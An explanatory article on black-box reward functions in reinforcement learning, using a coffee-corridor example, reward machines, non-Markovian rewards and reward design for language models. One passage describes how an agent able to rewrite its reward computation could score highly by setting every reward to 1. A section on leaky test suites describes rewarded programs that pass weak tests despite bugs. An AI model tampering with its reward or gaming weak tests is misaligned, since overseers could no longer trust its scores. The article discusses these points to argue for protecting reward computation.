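# Black-box rewards in reinforcement learning and the use of logical task specifications to give agents task structure

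## What a reinforcement learning agent is told about its task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. The method has produced controllers for simulated robots and programs that match or beat people at Go and StarCraft II. It has also made language models better at mathematics and programming.

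In most reinforcement learning research, the reward is the only information the agent receives about its task. The person who wrote the reward program knew the task's steps, their order and which events would make it fail, but the agent sees only the program's output after each action. Researchers therefore call such a reward function a black box. Since the late 2010s, some researchers have tried to give the agent more information. The designer writes the task in a formal language, often a temporal logic (a logic for statements about the order of events), and the learning algorithm uses the structure of that statement along with the reward.

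### A corridor with a coffee machine

A simple example is a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, with a coffee machine in cell 0 and an office in cell 4. The agent starts in cell 2 and moves one cell left or right on each step; a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. It picks up coffee automatically on entering cell 0. The agent earns 1 when it reaches the office after fetching coffee, which ends the attempt, and 0 on every other step. The task is a simplified version of the office-floor running example in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018).

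The cell number is the *state*, the description of its situation that the agent receives at each step. Left and right are the *actions*. The number the agent receives after taking an action in a state is the *immediate reward*. An *episode* is one attempt from start to finish. The best episode here goes left twice and then right four times, for 6 steps with rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

To compare episodes of different lengths, the agent weighs late rewards less than early ones. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number of at most 1, and the total is the *return*:

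$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the best episode is worth $0.9^5 = 0.59$. An agent that first walks to the office empty-handed, then goes back for the coffee and returns to the office needs 10 steps and gets $0.9^9 = 0.39$. Without discounting, both episodes would be worth 1, and the agent would have no reason to prefer the shorter route. A textbook section, *Reinforcement Learning Problem*, interprets a discount of 0.9 as a 0.1 chance that the agent leaves the game at each step. The value 0.59 is then the probability that the agent stays in the game long enough to deliver the coffee.

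The standard mathematical model of all this is the *Markov decision process* (MDP), a tuple $\langle S, A, r, p, \gamma \rangle$:

- $S$ is a finite set of states, here the cells 0 to 4.
- $A$ is a finite set of actions, here left and right.
- $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. In the corridor these probabilities are all 0 or 1; for instance $p(1 \mid 2, \text{left}) = 1$.
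- $r(s, a, s')$ is the reward function, which assigns a number to each such step.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. The corridor is not quite Markov, because the reward depends on whether the agent has already fetched the coffee, and the cell number does not show that.

A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The agent's goal is to find an optimal policy, one with the highest expected return from every state.

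### How Q-learning uses the reward

Tabular Q-learning is among the simplest algorithms for finding such a policy, and several of the methods that exploit task structure are extensions of it. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry $q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action, ten entries in the corridor. Each entry estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. When an action leads from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm corrects one entry:

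$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a) \,\right]$$

The bracket is the gap between the new evidence and the old estimate. The new evidence is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available in the new state, or the reward alone if the episode has ended. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the gap to close. To keep trying different actions, the agent usually follows an *ε-greedy* rule, acting at random with some small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picking the action with the highest entry.

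The second half of the coffee task illustrates the update. Suppose the agent starts every episode in cell 0 with the coffee already in hand, so it needs to know only its cell number. Suppose also that it happens to walk straight to the office each time. All entries start at 0, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The entries for moving right then change as follows.

| After episode | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
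|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| In the limit | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first episode, only the last step changes an entry, because only that step earns a reward. In the second, the step from cell 2 to cell 3 has a target of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$, and its entry moves halfway to that target. The reward's effect spreads back one cell per episode and reaches cell 0 in the fourth.

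*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) lists the usual conditions under which Q-learning is guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy: the rewards are bounded, the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink at the right speed ($\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty$ and $\sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty$). The guarantee holds only in the limit, so it doesn't specify how many steps the agent needs. It also no longer applies when there are too many states for a table of values and a neural network has to estimate them instead.

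The reward appears once in the update formula, as a number for the step the agent has just taken. The formula doesn't use the rule that produced this number, so the algorithm runs the same way whether a reward of 1 came from two lines of code, a physics simulator or a person pressing a button.

### Why the agent gets only a number

*Reinforcement Learning Problem* defines the agent as starting with only the set of possible states and the set of possible actions. It is not given the dynamics (the transition probabilities) or the reward function. The same section illustrates this with a small grid game. Prizes appear in the corners, monsters damage the agent, and a repair station undoes the damage. The agent loses reward if a monster hits it when it is already damaged. A person who hears these rules sees at once what the repair station is for, but the agent has only 250 numbered states and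 four actions. It has no concept of damage and earns nothing for visiting the repair station, so it has to discover the station's use by chance while pursuing prizes.

*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) then made this definition a software convention. It released a collection of test problems, from Atari games to simulated robots, with a common interface: the algorithm submits an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The benchmarks were meant for general algorithms that do well without problem-specific engineering. A narrow interface suits that purpose because any algorithm can run on any environment, and nobody can build in knowledge of the game. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), the library's maintained successor, keeps this arrangement. Its central function, `step`, takes an action, draws the next state, computes $r(s,a,s')$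 internally and returns the result.

The interface can expose more about the reward than its total. According to the Farama Foundation's *Env* documentation, `step` also returns a dictionary of auxiliary information, which may contain the separate terms that add up to the total reward. The dictionary's contents are not standardized, so a general algorithm cannot rely on them. Towers and colleagues also describe a second form of environment, `FuncEnv`, in which the reward is a separate function that a program can evaluate for any state, action and next state. The library's designers could evidently have exposed more than a number, as they did in `FuncEnv`.

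Another reason for treating the reward as part of the environment is that the agent should not control it. In the standard formulation, the environment includes everything the agent cannot change at will, and this includes the reward computation even if it runs inside the same robot. The reward defines the task, and an agent that could rewrite it could easily get a high score by setting every reward to 1 and moving back and forth between cells 2 and 3. This is a good argument for preventing the agent from changing the reward computation, but not for preventing the agent from reading it. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, so an agent can know exactly how its rewards are computed and still face a hard problem, much as a chess player who knows what checkmate is still has to find one.

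### What "black box" means here

The reward program for the corridor could be as short as this:

```
if cell == 0: coffee = True
reward = 1 if (cell == 4 and coffee) else 0
```

The code specifies the two places that matter and their order, and it uses a variable to track whether the agent has finished the first part. An agent that takes the best route receives only the rewards 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1.

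A *black-box reward* is a reward function that the agent can query for a number but whose rules it cannot read. Usually, the agent learns the reward only for the step it actually took, and cannot find out what that step would have earned in a different situation, such as if it had been carrying coffee. With `FuncEnv`, an algorithm could also query rewards for steps that never happened, but the function remains a black box as long as the algorithm sees only the values it returns.

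Not knowing the dynamics is separate from not knowing the reward function. In the corridor, the dynamics include the fact that "left" leads from cell 2 to cell 1, while the reward function reflects the requirement that coffee comes before the office. A designer could give the agent a full map and hide the task, or could give it the two lines above and let it learn by trial what each action does. Most work on task specifications does the second.

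The phrase "black box" also has a more familiar use, for neural networks whose trained weights people cannot interpret. A black-box reward is one whose workings the agent cannot see, even if people can read the function. A reward can be opaque to both, as when a neural network computes it, but the corridor's reward is opaque only to the agent, since people can easily understand it.

### The argument for opening it

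In the opening paragraph of their 2018 paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues argue against treating the reward function as a black box.

1. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the agent has no model of its environment, and hence neither the transition probabilities nor the reward function.
2. For the transition probabilities this is reasonable.
3. There is less reason to hide the reward function. An artificial agent does not perceive reward by nature; someone has to program it, even for an agent that acts in the real world.
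4. The agent can nevertheless only query that program for the reward in the current situation. It has no access to the structures and high-level ideas that the programmer used.
5. An agent with access to the specification might be able to break the problem into parts and learn faster.

Hiding the reward function is therefore the designer's choice. The designer can't tell a robot the exact probability that its wheels will slip on a wet floor, because nobody knows it. But the designer has written the rule "coffee first, then the office" before training starts, and could give it to the robot.

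The claim that someone must program the reward is a little too strong. In *Reward Machines*, the longer version of the work, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) say that users have to program it "in most RL applications". That wording is safer because nobody can write down some rewards, such as a person's judgement of whether a joke is funny. But the claim holds for a large and growing share of current practice. Language-model developers now train heavily on verifiable rewards, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) defines as rewards decided by a program, for example by running a code patch against its tests.

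The last premise is a conjecture. If the state description records whether the agent has the coffee, plain Q-learning eventually reaches an optimal policy without reading the rule. Reading the rule also doesn't change the reward of 0 or 1 that each episode earns, so the best route stays the same. The rule can therefore help the agent in the corridor only by making it learn faster, and experiments are needed to determine how much faster.

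Showing the agent how its reward is structured also takes work. Toro Icarte and colleagues write the reward as a small state machine, called a reward machine. Krug and Neider point out that a reward machine needs an environment that reports events such as "the agent is at the coffee machine", which ordinary environments do not do. Someone has to write a program that detects these events for each environment, and often for each task. This work is a bigger obstacle than the software, since Toro Icarte and colleagues released an implementation in 2020 that is fully compatible with the Gym interface.

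Recent work on language models tests whether training on a single number wastes information. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) observe that the usual methods learn from one number per attempt, often just pass or fail, although a programming environment could also report the error that made the attempt fail. They used such reports to train an 8-billion-parameter model. On a set of competitive programming problems, it reached 48.8% accuracy, against 41.2% for a strong method that used only the number, and it matched that method's final score with a quarter of the generated attempts. The error reports cannot account for all of the gain, because the new method also scored higher, 70.2% to 66.6%, on science and tool-use tasks where the environment returned only the number. An error report also contains much less information than the rule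 behind the reward, since it can identify a division by zero on line 73 without including the full set of tests that the program has to pass.

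## What a single reward number leaves out

An agent that receives only a number after each action has to discover what its designer already knew: which earlier events mattered, how much of the task is done, why a step earned zero, which other orders of events would also complete the task, and what the same step would have earned at another stage. The agent needs extra steps in the environment to learn each of these. If it cannot take earlier events into account, it may never learn the task.

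### Which earlier events mattered

In the corridor, moving from cell 3 to cell 4 earns 0 before the agent has fetched coffee and 1 afterwards. After seeing both rewards, the agent can infer that something earlier made the difference, but not what it was. The cause could be the visit to cell 0, the number of steps taken, or the order in which the agent passed the other cells.

The best action in cell 2 also changes, from left before the agent has coffee to right afterward. A fixed rule based on position alone therefore fails, because always going left in cell 2 keeps the agent from reaching the office and always going right keeps it from reaching the coffee machine. A rule that chooses at random in the middle cells eventually finishes, but even with the best possible probabilities it takes about 28 steps on average, compared with 6 for an agent that remembers whether it has collected the coffee.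 Q-learning has the same problem because its single table entry for "right in cell 3" averages the action's different values before and after coffee.

A *non-Markovian reward* is one that depends on what happened earlier, and not only on the latest state and action. The concept goes back to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*. They observed that it is usually easy to describe a robot's situation so that its movements are Markovian, but often much harder to do so for its rewards. Their example also involves coffee: a robot should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone asked for it earlier, perhaps within the last $k$ steps. Formally, they kept the states, actions and transition probabilities of an MDP and replaced the reward $R(s_n)$ with

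$$R(\langle s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n \rangle),$$

a function of the whole sequence of states so far.

A reward function over histories can't be written out as a table, because there are infinitely many histories. Bacchus and colleagues instead used a finite list of temporal-logic formulas about the past, each with a value. The reward at each step is the sum of the values of the formulas true at that step.

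The standard solution methods also stop working. They compute the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it, which works only if future rewards don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. Without that assumption, a policy has to assign an action to every history. In the corridor, there are 64 possible action sequences after 6 steps and about 17 billion after 34.

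The usual remedy is to add the relevant part of the history to the state. In the corridor, one yes-or-no fact, "has coffee", is enough, and it increases the number of states from five to ten. Bacchus and colleagues warned that for larger tasks, finding a small enough addition by hand takes considerable cleverness. Their algorithm derives the addition from the formulas, and reward machines now provide the missing memory in a similar way.

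### How far the task has got

Fetching the coffee is half of the corridor task, but the agent receives a reward of 0 for it. Researchers call a reward *sparse* if it is zero on almost every step. Until the agent receives its first nonzero reward, every entry in its Q-table stays at 0, so no action ranks above another and the agent moves at random.

The average length of this wandering follows from a short calculation. Let $h_k$ be the average number of steps a random walker needs to get from cell $k$ to the coffee machine in cell 0, so that $h_0 = 0$. Each step goes left or right with probability one half, and a move into the wall at cell 4 leaves the walker there:

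$$h_k = 1 + \tfrac12 h_{k-1} + \tfrac12 h_{k+1} \quad (k = 1, 2, 3), \qquad h_4 = 1 + \tfrac12 h_3 + \tfrac12 h_4.$$

The last equation gives $h_4 - h_3 = 2$. Substituting it into the others gives $h_3 - h_2 = 4$, $h_2 - h_1 = 6$ and $h_1 - h_0 = 8$. The walker therefore needs $h_2 = 8 + 6 = 14$ steps on average to get from its starting cell to the coffee. The trip from cell 0 to the office in cell 4 mirrors the trip from cell 4 to cell 0, so it takes $h_4 = 20$ steps on average. The walker gets its first reward after $14 + 20 = 34$ steps on average, compared with 6 on the best route.

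The gap between the best route and a random walk widens as the corridor gets longer. In a corridor of 41 cells, with the start in the middle, the best route takes 60 steps, ten times as many as before. The random walker needs 2,860 steps, 84 times as many as before.

Torrey (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration*, describes sparse reward as causing a combinatorial explosion in training time. In the first room of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the player has to fetch a key and take it to a door without falling or touching a rolling skull. This takes several hundred well-chosen actions, and the deep Q-learning system that first mastered many Atari games did not learn it. People grasp the task easily. Torrey asked a colleague who had never played video games to watch a recording and describe it, and he summarized it as "the cowboy had to go get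 something and bring it up there". His summary gives the two stages and their order, which a player can learn from the score only after completing them.

Rewarding the agent more often helps only if the rewards track the right thing. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path sends the agent back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent has to remember what it has found. They changed only the reward and measured how often agents with different memory networks succeeded, averaging over ten training runs. The table gives results for three of the networks.

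| Reward | GRU | RetNet | GatedDeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 1 for success only | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Aligned: 0.1 for each advance along the path | 31% | 75% | 67% |
| Distractor: a tiny amount for re-entering known tiles | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Penalty: a small cost for each step off the path | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The distractor reward was as frequent as the aligned one, yet agents did worse with it than with the sparse reward. The penalty didn't change which policy was best, but agents trained with it learned to stay on familiar safe tiles until time ran out. A reward for progress helped, though how much varied greatly between networks. To write such a reward, the designer has to know what counts as progress.

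### Why a step earned zero

In the corridor, the agent earns 0 for bumping into a wall, for arriving at the office empty-handed and for every correct step except the last. A mining task in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) has more ways to fail. The agent has to bring gold or platinum to a marketplace, completing the steps in a prescribed order. It gets no reward if it breaks the order, never reaches the marketplace or steps on a trap. A successful run can also produce six zeros before its single 1. The agent receives the same 0 in all these cases, although it would need to react differently to each.

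A combination lock makes the cost easy to calculate. Suppose the lock has ten buttons and opens after the right sequence of five presses. There are $10^5 = 100{,}000$ possible codes, so someone who tries them one by one needs about 50,000 tries on average. Information theory measures what that person is missing in *bits*, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. The code holds $\log_2 100{,}000 = 16.6$ bits. A first failed try rules out one code in 100,000, which yields

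$$-\log_2\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right) \approx 0.000014 \text{ bits}.$$

A code with four correct presses fails in the same way as a code with none. If the lock instead clicked at each correct press and ignored wrong ones, the person could find the same code one press at a time, in 27.5 presses on average and at most 50. Each press would show whether one part of the code was correct.

Few tasks are as unforgiving as the lock. A random walker in the corridor finds the reward by chance because many different routes lead to it. The lock resembles tasks in which the agent must complete a long chain of specific steps and earns nothing for completing only some of them.

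### Other orders and other stages

An agent that receives a reward of 1 learns that its route was acceptable but learns nothing about the alternatives. Suppose the agent must also bring mail to the office. It picks up the mail automatically in cell 3 and may fetch the coffee and mail in either order. Fetching the coffee first still takes 6 steps and is worth 0.59, while fetching the mail first takes 8 steps and is worth $0.9^7 = 0.48$. An agent that happens to learn the longer route receives a 1 at the end of each episode and can find the shorter route only by trying it.

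In a corridor, an agent exploring at random soon finds both orders. With five errands there are 120 orders, and the agent has to try each one to learn whether it is allowed. The phrase "all five errands, in any order, then the office" allows all of them. Similarly, the mining task gives a reward of 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum, but an agent that has settled on gold has no sign that a better goal exists.

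The agent also cannot see what reward a step would have received at another stage of the task. If it enters the office without coffee, it has to walk four cells back to the coffee machine and four cells forward again to learn the reward for the same step with coffee. A program with access to the reward rule could compute both rewards from the one step by setting the variable "has coffee" to true or false.

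Adding "has coffee" to the state does not fix this by itself. The Q-table then has separate entries for cell 3 with and without coffee, and plain Q-learning updates only the entry that matches the agent's situation. The agent therefore has to learn twice how to cross the corridor, even though the layout is the same in both stages.

### Tasks that no Markovian reward can express

The problems so far arise when an agent learns from a suitable reward, but for some tasks no Markovian reward over the given states is suitable. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved this in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by treating the task and the reward separately. A designer first decides what she wants, for example by listing the acceptable policies, and then looks for a reward function under which every acceptable policy has a higher expected return from the starting state than every unacceptable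 one. They also considered tasks that rank policies and tasks that rank sequences of states and actions. For each of the three kinds, they found environments and tasks for which no Markovian reward works.

One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and the agent should use each action in exactly one state. For example, a robot might alternate between room 0 and room 1, leaving the light on or off at each visit. It should keep the light on in exactly one room, no matter which. The state is just the room the robot is in.

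Let $x_a$ be the reward for choosing $a$ in room 0, and $y_b$ the reward for choosing $b$ in room 1. The return of a policy that starts in room 0 and always makes these choices is

$$x_a + \gamma y_b + \gamma^2 x_a + \gamma^3 y_b + \dots = \frac{x_a + \gamma y_b}{1 - \gamma^2}.$$

The task puts two requirements on the rewards in room 1:

- "On in room 0, off in room 1" has to beat "on in both", so $y_{\text{off}} > y_{\text{on}}$.
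- "Off in room 0, on in room 1" has to beat "off in both", so $y_{\text{on}} > y_{\text{off}}$.

No pair of numbers satisfies both. The right choice in room 1 depends on what the robot did in room 0, and a Markovian reward cannot depend on that. A reward that also depends on the previous step can express the task by giving 1 whenever the robot's choice differs from its previous one. Abel and colleagues give a similar example in a grid, where the task is to always move in the same direction and a reward that depends on the previous step is again enough.

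To see how common such tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. For each set, an efficient algorithm then either constructed a suitable reward or showed that none exists. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, so the counterexamples are not isolated. But a random set of policies poorly represents a task that somebody wants done, so the experiment doesn't show how often designers run into the problem. Another of their counterexamples is also less worrying in practice, because its good and bad policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches.

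Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, later worked out exactly when a Markovian reward exists, under their own definition of a goal. They start from the designer's preferences between histories, or between gambles over histories. If these preferences obey the four standard axioms of rational choice, it is possible to give each history $h$ a utility $u(h)$ and to pay the agent the change in utility at each step. This reward always exists, but it may depend on the entire history. A Markovian reward exists if and only if the preferences also obey a fifth axiom, which the paper calls *temporal γ-indifference*. The utilities then satisfy

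$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\, u(h),$$

where $t \cdot h$ is the step $t$ followed by the history $h$, and the discount $\gamma(t)$ may differ from step to step. They also formalized the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean.

The coffee task breaks the fifth axiom if the agent sees only its cell number. Suppose one history goes from cell 1 to the office and another goes from cell 1 to cell 2 and back. Without coffee, both have utility 0. If a visit to cell 0 is added before each, the formula says both should again have equal utility, $r(t)$. But the first is now a successful delivery, while the second still has utility 0. The conflict disappears once the state includes "has coffee".

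Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed that a reward with several components can characterize every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. A scalar Markovian reward is still convenient because, as Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, it suits the dynamic programming on which many planning and learning algorithms rely.

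### One final score in language-model training

Language-model training has a problem similar to the corridor's, on a much larger scale. The model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a program then checks the result. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) describes the reward as 0 at every token before the last, with a final reward that often shows only whether the answer is right.

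A common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same question. In its simplest form, it credits each attempt with its score minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. Every token in an attempt receives the same credit. *RISE* (2026) notes that the training signal therefore cannot separate helpful reasoning steps from irrelevant or harmful ones. If all eight attempts fail, every credit is 0, and *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that learning then halts. The random walker is in the same position before its first delivery.

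The lock calculation applies here too. If a model passes with probability $p$, the result of one attempt carries on average

$$-p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at most, when $p = 0.5$, and only 0.08 bits when $p = 0.01$. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) spreads that single bit over the length of an attempt. Long reasoning attempts ran to more than 10,000 tokens, and long software tasks to perhaps a million, so the model gets less than one bit per 10,000 to 1,000,000 tokens. Ordinary pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token of existing text, offers about 3 bits per token by the essay's estimate.

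These figures are upper limits on the available information, and the essay distinguishes them from what a model actually learns. One bit about whether a program works may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a web comment. Scores for partial success would raise the limit.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) compared learning from a final score with learning from a grade on every token. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, then used it as a teacher for a fresh copy of the original model. The copy wrote its own answers, and the teacher graded each token by how likely it would have been to write the same one. The copy reached the teacher's level in 7 to 10 times fewer training steps than reinforcement learning had, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. The comparison favours the detailed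 grades because the teacher had already found a good strategy, but it shows how quickly a model can learn a strategy from feedback more informative than a final score.

The self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues needs no separate teacher. The model makes an attempt, receives feedback, and then rereads the attempt with the feedback. Each token gains or loses credit depending on whether it now looks more or less likely. In one example, the model had to write a Python function returning all numbers from 1 to *n*, and wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. After the feedback "Don't include n", the method marked the end of the range as the mistake and left most of the answer alone.

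This method uses feedback with more information and gives each token its own credit. To separate the effects of these two changes, Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token credits into one number per attempt. This version still beat GRPO on programming problems, so the added information helped even without token-level credit. Token-level credit improved the results further.

They also compared kinds of feedback. The model started at 27.9% accuracy. After 60 training steps, it reached 39.9% with only the program's output, such as error messages, and 42.6% with only one of its own successful attempts as a sample solution. With both, it reached 48.3%. Error messages are available even when every attempt has failed, which matters most on hard problems. On questions where the original model had less than a 3% chance of success in 64 attempts, the method needed about a third as many attempts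 as repeated sampling to find a solution.

The gains shrank on smaller models, and the method did worse than GRPO on one with 1.5 billion parameters. The model has to interpret the feedback well enough to find its own mistake. A Q-learning agent in a corridor cannot read an error message, so its designer has to supply the task's structure in a form the learning algorithm can use directly.

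## Deciding whether to give the agent a logical specification

A designer can give the agent a logical specification if somebody can write down the rule behind the reward and a program can detect the events that the rule mentions. The corridor task meets both conditions, because its rule is "coffee first, then the office" and a program can detect both events from the cell number. Other tasks meet the conditions only partly or not at all, depending mostly on where the reward value comes from.

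### Where the reward comes from

If the reward is a program over detectable events, the designer can give the agent the whole rule, including the order of the steps and the events that make an attempt fail. In an office example by Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent has to deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations, a rule that involves three events (coffee, office, decoration).

A test suite is also a program. *What Broke & Why* recommends such rewards wherever the task permits them, because a program gives the same answer the same score every time and an agent can't raise its score through flattery. But a test suite lists requirements for the finished answer, not the steps for producing it, and the list is often incomplete. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a collection of short Python exercises that had about three tests each, plus a larger set of about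 105 tests each generated by another project. Zhang trained a small language model with the original tests as its reward, then examined 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the larger set and found real bugs in about 48% of them. A wrong program that passes a weak test once passes it every time, so these errors don't average out. They did little damage in this study, where a model trained on the larger set scored only 0.2 percentage points higher on new exercises. Still, an agent that read the three tests would learn only part of what the designer wanted.

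Rewards based on physical measurements have a different structure, made up of targets and distances, with no order of steps for a logical specification to reveal. *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller for a tokamak, a device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Its reward combines the errors in two quantities, the plasma's thermal energy and a measure of the magnetic field near its edge, and a failed step earns −1. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), the reward encourages the controller to bring the plasma closer to a target height. Logic becomes useful if timing matters too, as in "reach the target within two seconds, then stay there". Signal temporal logic, a logic for statements about measured quantities over time, can express this.

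A reward model trained on human judgements has no written rule to show the agent. People compare answers, and a neural network learns to predict which ones they prefer. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) calls the result an opaque "black box", and it is opaque to people as well as to the agent.

A designer can instead build a reward that people can read. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models into 329 scoring criteria, such as whether an answer overstates certainty or gives excessively harsh feedback, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scored each answer on every criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores, with weights that people can read and change. When the researchers raised the weight on fulfilling requests, the trained models became more helpful but also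 more harmful.

Other rubrics use yes-or-no verdicts. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion $j$, giving a verdict $v_j$ of 0 or 1. With weights $w_j$, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}.$$

*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives sample criteria for grading an answer that introduces reinforcement learning: 3 points for a clear step-by-step structure, 6 for explaining the key elements, and −7 for confusing the environment with the reward. An answer that does all three earns $(3 + 6 - 7)/9 = 0.22$. The rubric shows that the answer lost most of its points for a single confusion, which can't be seen from the score alone.

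Showing a model its rubric throughout training can also hurt its performance. Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that initially scored 23.4 on a set of medical questions. It reached 52.0 when they used the rubric only to compute the reward, but 36.8 when they also kept the rubric in the prompt throughout training. Showing the rubric early and then removing it worked best, at 56.4. They suggest that a model that sees the rubric for too long comes to depend on it. This is less of a risk with a reward machine, because the agent can keep using the machine after training.

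### Does someone have to program the reward?

The argument for showing the agent its reward function assumes that someone must program the reward. Physical measurements seem to be an exception, because the number comes from the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect agents to learn increasingly from such signals. For example, a health assistant could learn from its user's heart rate, and a teaching assistant from exam results.

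But someone still has to choose the signals and decide how to combine them. If the goal is to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps, and the weight on each is part of the rule. If a person writes the rule as a formula, as in the tokamak examples, the assumption holds and the designer can show the formula to the agent. Silver and Sutton also suggest that a neural network could combine the signals and adapt to the user's feedback. In that case nobody has written the rule down, even though every input is a measurement.

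For a model trained on human judgements, the assumption fails. Engineers write the code that trains the network, but that code doesn't contain the rule for scoring an answer. The designer has to write a rule first, as Gaebler and colleagues did, and this new reward may disagree with the old one. For two of the three language models they tested, their readable reward agreed with standard reward models on helpfulness and harm about as often as the standard reward models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower on their other evaluations.

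### Other ways to pass on what the designer knows

A logical specification is only one way to give an agent prior knowledge. The table applies the main alternatives to the coffee task.

| Form | What the agent gets | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal sequence | A fixed list: coffee, then office | No loops and no free choice of order |
| Options or MAXQ hierarchy | Separate subtasks, such as "get coffee" | Can exclude the best policy |
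| Policy sketch | The subtasks' names in order, but no signal when one is complete | The agent has to learn where each subtask ends |
| Hindsight relabelling | After an attempt that ended in cell 3, a lesson in how to reach cell 3 | Covers goals to reach, but not events to avoid on the way |
| Demonstrations | Recordings of an expert delivering coffee | Needs an expert, and the agent has to infer the rule |
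| Hand-made dense reward | Small payments for progress, such as moving towards the coffee | The designer has to adjust it to each environment |
| Advice in temporal logic | A suggestion to get coffee before going to the office | Needs a rough idea of how to follow it, and can delay the best policy |

Singh proposed subgoal sequences in 1992. The agent learns a separate policy for each subgoal, and another component learns when to switch between them. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that reward machines can express more, including loops and steps that can be done in any order. Hindsight relabelling can produce policies that work for goals the agent never saw in training. When Toro Icarte and colleagues wrote, it was unclear how to do this with reward machines.

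Demonstrations leave the rule ambiguous. A recording of the best route in the corridor fits both "fetch coffee, then go to the office" and "go to the end of the corridor, then to the office". Dense rewards are easier for the agent to learn from but harder to reuse. *Tiered Reward* (2022) criticizes standard reward design for depending on the specific environment. In the corridor, a reward for each step to the left helps only if the coffee machine is on the left.

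### Why a hierarchy can exclude the best policy

In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the programmer divides a task into subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each. An *option* is such a policy together with rules for where it can start and when it stops. The MAXQ method arranges subtasks in a tree. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* acknowledges that a hierarchy's constraints may make it impossible to learn the optimal policy.

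A small change to the corridor shows why. Suppose we add a cell 5 just beyond the office and put a second coffee machine there. From cell 2, the old machine is two steps away and the new one is three. An agent that learns "get coffee" as a separate subtask, with a reward for finishing quickly, goes left to the old machine. It then needs four more steps to reach the office, for a total of 6 steps and a return of 0.59. It would do better to walk past the office, pick up coffee in cell 5 and turn back, which takes 4 steps and gives a return of $0.9^3 = 0.73$.

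Researchers call a policy *recursively optimal* when it solves each subtask as well as possible, even if the combination is poor. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) gives the example of an agent that leaves a room by the nearest exit, wherever it is going next. In MAXQ, the programmer can avoid this by giving the subtask the destination, but the subtask is then harder to reuse because its solution depends on what comes afterwards.

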